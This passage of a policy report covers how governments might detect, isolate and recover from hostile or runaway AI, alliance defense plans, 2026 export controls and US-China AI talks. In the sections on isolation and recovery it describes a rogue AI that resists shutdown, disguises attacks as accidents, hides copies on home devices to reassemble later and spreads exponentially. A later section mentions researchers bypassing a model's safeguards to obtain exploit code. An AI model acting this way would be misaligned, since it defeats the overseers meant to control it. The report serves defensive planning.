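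By late 2026, parts of such a system existed. The White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, on July 14, and it was already operating when officials announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a hearing in June that the forum has a private channel through which AI companies share information about capabilities, flaws and threats. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to spread warnings across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive describes the center as still at the planning stage, and CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends including AI companies in it.

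None of these three is designed as the classified, two-way channel that Hersman wants. Even that channel would not have identified OpenAI's models immediately in July, because OpenAI had not noticed what they were doing. But Hugging Face could have used it to send a description of the attack to every major developer at once and ask them to check their logs.

### Isolating the AI

Gruetzemacher recommends different methods of isolation for accidents and for an AI that resists control. Accidents include several AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a stock-market "flash crash". *Circuit breakers*, which automatically stop a process when it crosses a set limit, suit such accidents, and operators can reset them quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already use them.

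An AI that resists control may adapt to a cutoff or wait for it to end. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a series of deliberate, escalating steps. Each step needs approval at a higher level than the last and stays in place until investigators verify that the threat is gone. Class 0 measures affect at most one data center. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centers, parts of the network or autonomous robots. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could itself be catastrophic.

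Automatic cutoffs become riskier the more they disconnect, because a false alarm does more damage. Suppose a breaker has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, which works out to about one every three years. If it controls one data center, each false alarm takes that center offline for a few hours, but if it controls a country's network, the whole country goes offline. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2.

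For the deliberate steps, Gruetzemacher suggests acting when the damage from an incident is about as large as the damage the measure itself would do. Waiting for losses to reach that point could be a mistake, because a shutdown can prevent only future harm. A better rule is to act when

p × L > C

where L is the further loss the AI would cause, p is the chance that the measure prevents it, and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose an AI has done $5 billion of damage and would do another $100 billion, and shutting down a region's networks would cost $20 billion. If the shutdown has a 50% chance of working, it saves $50 billion on average and is worth doing now, even though losses are still far below $20 billion. If its chance is only 10%, it saves $10 billion on average and is not worth the cost.

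The chance of containing an AI falls as it spreads. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on a few computers that authorities can identify. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, one copy would become about a million in five days. A frontier model needs powerful hardware, so real growth would probably slow much sooner, but the calculation shows why a government can't wait for a complete investigation before isolating the first data center.

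Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification and admits that the isolation methods need more development. Those omissions matter because officials must first decide whether they face an accident or an attack, and an AI capable of deception might disguise its attack as an accident.

### Three last resorts

If isolation fails, a government might consider acting against the AI everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three ways the United States might do this quickly and alone if a rogue AI threatened the survival of the government or humanity. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

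Governments could detonate a nuclear warhead high above the ground to produce an **electromagnetic pulse**, which can damage electronics below. The peak field is about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter wire and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field by a factor of ten, and the large data centers that would be the main targets may be similarly shielded.

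Each blast produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 blasts, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The blasts would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI kept running on shielded machines.

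**A global internet shutdown** would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. One method targets the system that networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes from this system, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.

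Governments could also target the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is the more practical target because nine of the twelve organizations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of the address records would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

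Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain.

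Any of these methods would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and military operations. They would also leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI that governments could send against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to break into computers that didn't belong to the government, and the vermin could be hard to remove afterward. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

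The main difficulty is that the restrictions keeping the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Without them, the hunter could go rogue too. It would have an important advantage in computing power, since it could openly use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but these tools remain speculative.

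Vermeer suggests that a government might combine the three measures, using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort. The measures could also interfere with one another, since an AI hunting the rogue AI can't follow it through a network that its own side has shut down.

Under the p × L > C rule, only an extreme threat could justify these options, because their p is low or unknown and their C is enormous. Vermeer deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a data center, because they lack global reach, so this pessimism does not apply to them. Vermeer concludes that rapid local and national action, planned with partners beforehand, is more promising than a single country acting alone, and that preventing such a crisis is essential.

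### Recovery

Restoring service too early could restart the attack. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a step, *threat neutralization*, between isolation and full recovery. After an accident, this may only require disabling the mechanism through which several AI systems triggered one another. A hostile AI, however, might have hidden pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are ending and then reassembles the AI. Gruetzemacher would use hunter AIs at this stage rather than during the initial emergency, when cutting off power or networks works faster.

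Machines could restart in a "safe mode" that limits what they can do while investigators check them. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be the surest solution, but Gruetzemacher doubts any government would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. Officials would more likely have to reconnect systems in stages, without being certain that every copy of the AI was gone.

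The response itself may do much of the damage. A shutdown lasting days could stop deliveries of food and medicine, and a long power cut would endanger people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher's priorities for preparation are therefore food, medicine and electricity. These preparations also affect decisions earlier in the crisis, because they reduce C, the cost of a shutdown. In the regional network shutdown example, halving the cost from $20 billion to $10 billion would make the shutdown worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%, instead of 20%.

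## How can allies defend themselves together?

Allies can defend themselves together by repairing the software they share, warning one another of attacks and jointly testing dangerous models. They already do some of each. But most of this cooperation is advice and research, and in 2026 the US government twice kept its partners from using or testing new American models.

### Why one country's security depends on others

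An American factory that uses Siemens controllers has to wait for a German company to fix flaws in them, and French plants that use Danfoss controllers depend on a Danish company. The PHP flaws of October 2026 exposed websites in every country at once, and the patch protected all of them, including those in countries that had paid nothing to find the flaws.

Problems can also spread between countries through shared networks. Many European countries run their power grids as one connected system, so a large failure in one country can black out its neighbors. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen points out that allies' financial systems are interconnected too.

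Allies also hold one another's secrets. If Britain tells Canada how it detects a particular group of hackers, a break-in at a Canadian ministry could reveal the method, and the hackers would then change their habits in both countries.

The dependence is most one-sided in AI itself. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that they produced all 50 top-ranked models. Defenders in other countries have to either rent an American model or download a model, and the best ones to download are Chinese.

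### A plan with three circles

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, December 2024) is the most detailed plan for an alliance against AI threats. It proposes three circles of cooperation, each larger and less secretive than the one inside it. The paper calls on governments to prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the best AI, and for the loss of control of a very capable model. Its other two authors are Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND.

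| Circle | Members | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI Defense | The United States and Britain, then selected allies | Assess the gravest threats and develop countermeasures, mostly in secret |
| Producers and suppliers | Countries that make chips or AI, and the AI security institutes | Agree on safeguards, guidance and eventually standards |
| The wider world | Any country | Share scientific evidence about AI's risks, and its benefits |

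The smallest circle would do the most dangerous work. Its researchers would build harmful models to learn how to counter them and what signs might reveal that an enemy was building one, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous viruses. The coalition would rely heavily on AI companies, so it would protect their trade secrets and leave regulation to each national government.

Zelikow and colleagues would start with the British and American AI institutes, which were already testing models together, and then add other members. They advise against automatically including all of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That alliance grew out of wartime cooperation on intercepting signals, and a country good at intercepting signals may have little to offer on AI. They do not name the other allies they would invite, and they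 expect that choice to be among the hardest decisions.

The second circle could be a suppliers' group made up of the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel, which dominate the making of AI hardware outside China. In one version, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accept safeguards, and could cut off chips to any that broke the rules. This version is modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help countries with civilian nuclear power if they gave up military uses. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is worth studying but don't endorse it.

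For the widest group of countries, they point to an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including China, were taking part at the time.

### Doubts about arms control

Zelikow and colleagues think Cold War arms control is a poor template for AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, whereas companies control the most advanced AI. When Zelikow and colleagues wrote, governments had barely begun to study what an enemy could do with AI. They think it would be premature to divide countries into haves and have-nots by treaty, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, when the haves had not agreed on their own principles.

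They also find the record of agreements open to every country discouraging, especially those on biological and chemical weapons. The successful nuclear agreements relied on some understanding of each side's security needs and on practical ways to check compliance. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

The point about checking compliance remains the strongest, because inspectors can count missile silos but can't easily find a model copied onto a few drives. The point about company control is weaker now, because in June 2026 the US government got a company to switch off two models within hours. An alliance can also do only part of what a treaty does, since it can make its members harder to attack but places no limits on countries outside it.

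### How many members?

A larger coalition is more likely to notice an attack and more likely to leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has a 5% chance of leaking a shared secret and a 20% chance of detecting a given attack. For a coalition of *n* members:

P(the secret stays safe) = 0.95ⁿ

P(at least one member detects the attack) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Members | Secret stays safe | Someone detects the attack | Both |
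|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| 8 | 66% | 83% | 55% |
| 15 | 46% | 96% | 45% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.9% | 21% |

If every member shares everything, the best group size is eight, which gives only a 55% chance of both keeping the secret and detecting the attack. With two circles, one of five members who share secrets and one of thirty who share warnings, that chance rises to about 77%, because the secret stays safe 77% of the time and someone detects the attack 99.9% of the time.

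Sharing warnings works only if countries can act on them without knowing the secrets behind them. This is often possible. For example, a government can tell thirty others to block an internet address without revealing that a spy supplied it.

The formulas assume independence, which means that one member leaking or missing an attack doesn't change the chance that another will. The last column also assumes that leaks and detections are unrelated. Real allies are less independent, since members with the same detection software will tend to miss the same attacks. In the extreme case, where all thirty members miss the same attacks, together they detect an attack only as often as one member would, 20% of the time.

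Leaks that happen together have the opposite effect on the figures. If every leak came from a single event, such as a break-in to a shared messaging system, the secret would stay safe 95% of the time regardless of the number of members, so the 21% figure for thirty members would be too pessimistic.

Members also differ in how likely they are to leak. Adding a careless sixth member, with a 20% chance of leaking, cuts the five-member coalition's chance of keeping a secret from 77% to 62%, while adding a careful one, with a 1% chance, hardly changes it. This supports choosing members one at a time, as Zelikow and colleagues advise, over admitting an existing alliance as a block.

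### How much of the plan exists

By late 2026 the outer circles partly existed. A network of AI security institutes met regularly, though without China. The United Nations had planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July, along with a new scientific report. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned beforehand that global rules were a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. It also said that the US administration preferred to deal with countries one at a time. The suppliers' group does not appear to exist. The United States controls chip exports mainly through its own rules and by pressing allies to match them.

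No government has announced anything like the Coalition for AI Defense. Countries do some of the work proposed for it through bilateral agreements and the Five Eyes, though the plan expresses reservations about using that alliance.

### The Five Eyes statement

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint warning about AI. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain each had one signatory, and the United States had two, from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and said the timeline was months, not years.

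They asked the leaders of companies and other organizations to take five steps:

1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer get patches.
4. Limit who can use critical systems, and check their identity more strictly.
5. Practice responding to a break-in before one happens.

The agencies also urged defenders to use AI themselves. Their statement is not binding, sets no deadlines, provides no money and does not commit any of the five governments to help the others. The agencies said the steps were not new, only more urgent. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they cited no secret evidence for their forecast and that the advice has hardly changed in decades.

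The forecast is too vague to score exactly. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking ability like that of the restricted models would be widely available within the year. On that reading it was right, because less than five months later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests.

Advice can still be good even if it is old, and a company that operates in all five countries benefits from getting the same advice from each government.

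The alliance also has no dependable way to pass on what an AI company knows. When OpenAI discovered that its model had been inside an Australian government portal, it emailed a warning to a public inbox. Australia and the United States have shared some of their most secret intelligence for decades, but that relationship did not speed up the warning.

### Testing models together

The AI security institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union formed a network in November 2024. In December 2025 the British government announced that the network would drop "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, with Britain as coordinator.

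Members of the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have tested AI agents together. The network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan that covered cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise was meant to improve the testers' shared methods, not to give people practice in defending computer networks. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. The network, which now calls itself NAAIMES, also focused on evaluation in its first guidance document, which is meant to help outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026).

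The institutes also share Inspect, free model-testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Japan can use it to repeat a British test exactly, which makes their results comparable. However, a fault in Inspect could mislead several governments at once.

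The joint work of most immediate use to defenders was the British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two countries' institutes reported their results on July 23, four days before that deadline, so defenders had some warning of what anyone would soon be able to download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. But it completed an attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The results suggest that poorly protected office networks needed attention before up-to-date browsers did.

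Allies also practice defending networks together. Since 2010, NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia has run Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams protect simulated networks from live attackers. The participants get to know the people they would call in an emergency. An exercise with a frontier model as the attacker would also test whether the teams could share warnings fast enough, since a model can get through a hardened network in an afternoon.

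In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports and share lessons on keeping services running through a crisis. They will only "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. The agreement resembles a small part of the inner circle, but it does not include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

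### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. It made Claude Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

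The US government learned of this and, on June 12, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

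The Commerce Department's order used export law in a new way. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said in three published opinions that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. But the order treated a person in Paris typing a question to a computer in the United States as an export. It also required a license for every foreigner in the world, relying on a rule about foreign military intelligence that was written with countries such as China and Russia in mind. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

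IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said that the bypass was minor and that the order must be a misunderstanding.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France from June 15 to 17. They discussed exempting a limited number of trusted partners from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), but the summit did not settle who would qualify.

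On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, all of them American, according to Chatham House. On June 30 it lifted the controls entirely, and the next day Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide. By then the company had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its partners abroad.

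### What the order cost allied defenders

The European Union negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access in early June, but the EU lost it within days. Many of the roughly 200 institutions in Project Glasswing, including foreign ones, were candidates for Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts that more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington to lift the ban.

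Nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because of the interruption, but the earlier example of an ordinary company illustrates its possible effect. That company repairs its flaws 16 days before attackers catch up. If it had lost its model for 19 days, from June 12 to July 1, while it was still searching for flaws, it would have finished three days too late. Defenders abroad who were waiting for Mythos 5 lost more than 19 days.

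The government's worry was reasonable, because any one of a restricted model's 200 users could let an outsider in. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, and these chances are independent, there is only a 13% chance that no outsider gets in. An unauthorized group had already gained access to Mythos that spring. Fable 5 was also riskier than an ordinary public model, because only its safeguards kept users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a general way around those safeguards.

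A short pause to repair the safeguards is therefore defensible, but restricting use by nationality is much harder to justify. The order barred a vetted engineer at a British bank from using the model but would have let any American with a credit card use Fable 5. Anthropic's tests also suggest that the pause denied attackers very little. Every model the company tried could write the same exploit as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, an older Chinese model. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but others can check it because Kimi K2.7 is openly available.

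### Britain loses its early look

The second interruption, in September, affected testers instead of users. Britain's AI Security Institute normally examines new models before the public gets them. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. In June, however, the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

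The institute got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it had no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill. Other countries depend on that goodwill too, because the best public evidence about AI's ability to attack networks, including the Zero Energy results, comes from the institute.

An ally could give its testers legal powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, contrasts the American approach, which uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees first, with the EU's AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office demand information and carry out its own evaluations. But if the US government ordered a company to withhold a model and the EU ordered the company to hand it over, the company would have to break American or EU law or stay out of the European market.

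### Should allies build their own AI?

Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey in England, take the June order as a warning to every country without a leading AI company. Such a country could lose access to American models overnight, and with them its best defensive tools, while attackers kept using stolen accounts and open-weight models.

They compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, a close ally, still spent billions building its own system, Galileo, because it could not be sure the United States would keep a promise.

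Building a frontier model is much harder than copying GPS because the frontier keeps advancing. The cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public AI program, uses about 5 megawatts. The European Union plans four or five centers with around 100,000 chips each, but it would have to import the chips, and a single American site already has some 550,000. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to independence at the frontier.

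They recommend that a country take the more modest step of building data centers under its own control to run models made elsewhere. This would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country should store the weights of a good open model there, so that nobody can cut off access, and regularly practice switching to it. It should also use at least two outside suppliers, preferably from different countries, and train people who can test and adapt the models.

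The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro has made this fallback more useful than it was when they wrote in August. A European agency that saved that model's weights could search its own software for flaws with a tool about as strong as the one it lost in June. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run Kimi K3, which a government can afford but a town's water utility can't.

The fallback still trails the best closed models by months, and it replaces dependence on the United States with some dependence on China, which could stop its companies from publishing future models. Users also can't be certain that a foreign model has no hidden faults, though running it on an isolated machine limits what such a fault could do. Woodward and Rogoyski add that American pressure on Chinese open models could also remove this option, which is another reason to keep a copy.

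They expect some readers to object that June was an exception, since the controls lasted less than three weeks. The September request, which came after their paper, makes that objection less convincing. They also warn governments not to neglect ordinary security while pursuing AI. They think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on basic protection of critical infrastructure almost certainly does more good today than a pound spent training a model.

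An ally cannot secure reliable access to the newest American models by spending more at home, so Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate for it. They suggest that Washington publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance, and exempt allied defenders. Washington could do all three and still keep the power to stop a dangerous release. Allies have some leverage because the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands. But a threat to withhold either would be hard to believe, since a chip shortage would also hurt the allies' own defenders.

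## Can rival states cooperate on this?

Rival states can cooperate most easily when a broken promise would leave the honest side about as safe as before. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and both governments put this in writing. By early December neither had publicly explained how the channel would work. More ambitious cooperation, such as inspecting each other's data centers, could achieve more, but cheating would also do more damage.

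### What a rival could gain by cheating

| Form of cooperation | What a cheat could gain | Loss to the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Cause panic with a false alarm | Small, if it checks before acting |
| Notice of an escaped AI | Pass off a deliberate attack as an accident | Small, if it asks for evidence |
| Agreement to spare certain systems | Plant malware in them and save it for a war | Small, if it keeps defending them |
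| Sharing software flaws | Use the flaws before anyone patches them | Large |
| Joint shutdown | Keep its own AI running and pull ahead | Large |
| Inspection | Hide a facility, or use visits to plan sabotage | Large |

A hotline needs little trust because neither side has to believe what the other says. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a hotline to China for the days when nobody knew who was attacking. A state is more likely to refuse a call than to lie on one. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense chiefs, and Beijing refused.

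Both governments gain from honest notice that an AI has escaped. The AI may attack its home country too, and the other government might otherwise mistake an accident for an act of war. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Suppose American officials trace an attack to China and think there is a 60% chance it was deliberate and a 40% chance it was an accident. They also think Beijing would report a real accident 90% of the time and would falsely claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. If Beijing reports an accident, the chance that it is telling the truth is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 67%. If Beijing also sends activity logs that it could fake convincingly only 5% of the time, the chance rises to about 98%. The two countries should therefore agree in advance what evidence a warning will include.

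Countries have already promised to spare some systems. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a set of voluntary norms, including one against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into US infrastructure networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Hidden access does no damage until someone uses it, so a state can spend years preparing to break the promise without openly breaking it. The promise may still restrain a government in peacetime, but it isn't a good reason for utilities to relax their defenses.

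Sharing flaws is much riskier. If an American company told Beijing about a flaw in pump controllers that take six months to patch, Chinese hackers would have six months to use it. Both governments also have reasons to keep flaws to themselves. The United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose and which to keep for spying, and since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Sharing finished patches is safer because a patch helps whoever installs it.

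In a joint shutdown, each country would switch off data centers that a rogue AI might have entered. A country that secretly kept its data centers running would gain computing power relative to its rival, and might let the AI survive and spread again. The two countries could shut down in stages and monitor each other's electricity use, but a data center can use power for something other than what its owner claims.

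Inspectors could visit data centers, though they would be better at finding large violations than small ones. Suppose a country declares 100 data centers and inspectors visit ten at random. If a banned training run uses 20 of the sites, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one of them. If it uses a single site, the chance is 10%, and if it uses a site the country never declared, the chance is zero. The inspected country also has to let foreign officials into buildings that hold its most valuable models, and a spy among them could learn where to cut the power.

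### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which announced the dialogue alongside tariff reductions. Using an existing forum made the dialogue easy to start, but it could also make the AI talks vulnerable to future tariff disputes.

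Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents as a single item. It adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

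The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains nearly the same AI commitments as the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions together. The Americans write "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promise the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese write "in" November. These differences matter less than the fact that neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

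On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

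A warning to another state can fail if officials there don't pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. They had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody told the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. An alert about AI could similarly reach a trade ministry but not the engineers who run a power grid.

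Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention any agreement on military AI. The same day, Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

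The claim of a military agreement comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, quotes several versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would let the drone choose its target once a person had ordered the operation. Bessent did not say whether an AI-run attack on a power grid would count as a major military operation, which is the most important question for people defending the grid.

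Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne quotes a written text of the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that, at the end of November, neither government had explained how it would work. The agreement may be real, and it is close to China's public position, since Beijing affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But unless the two governments publish a text, generals in either country cannot look up what Xi promised or quote it in a dispute.

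No public report of a separate dialogue session in November had appeared by early December. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard it as the November session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does defense reassure a rival or alarm it?

A country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to attack. Its rival therefore has some reason to worry about its defenses, even those that can't be used to attack, such as a stronger password on a water pump.

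Suppose a government is considering a surprise cyberattack that would cripple its rival. Success is worth 100 points to the government, and failure leads to retaliation that does it 200 points of damage. If the attack has a 60% chance of success, the average result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so a government that reasons this way will not attack. The table shows how the result changes if hardening halves the chance of success or cuts the damage from retaliation to 50 points.

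| Who hardens | Chance of success | Cost of retaliation | Average result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 200 | −20 |
| Only the target | 30% | 200 | −110 |
| Only the attacker | 60% | 50 | +40 |
| Both | 30% | 50 | −5 |

An attack becomes much less attractive if only the target hardens its systems, and worthwhile if only the attacker does. If both harden, an attack still isn't worthwhile, but it is closer to worthwhile than if neither had. Different numbers would change that last result. Hardening by both would also reduce the suffering in both countries if an attack came anyway, a benefit not included in the table.

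American and Soviet leaders faced a version of this problem with missile defense. A shield over a country's cities might tempt its leaders to strike first, because they could hope to shoot down the few missiles the other side had left. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such shields, but they left each other free to harden missile silos and hide submarines, which protected the ability to retaliate.

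On this reasoning, the safest systems to harden are those a country would need in order to respond to an attack, such as military communications and early-warning networks. Hardening power grids and payment systems is more ambiguous, because it also weakens a rival's ability to retaliate. But a secure grid does not stop a nuclear missile, so neither country could feel safe from the other's worst retaliation. If hardening made a country bolder, it would probably be in smaller conflicts fought through hacking. Both countries also have to protect their grids from criminals and terrorists, whatever the other thinks.

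Tools that find software flaws are a better reason for alarm. When Anthropic gave Mythos to American companies and the NSA, Chinese officials could see that an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks had gained an unusually good tool for finding weaknesses in them. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported are still unpatched, and an American agency might use any of them against Chinese computers running the same software. Patching them faster would improve security and make Anthropic's program look less like preparation for an attack.

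Officials can also turn an argument for defense into an argument for racing. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official who feared American models could make the same argument for Chinese laboratories, and both countries would then speed up AI development in the name of protecting themselves.

### Peace through threatened sabotage

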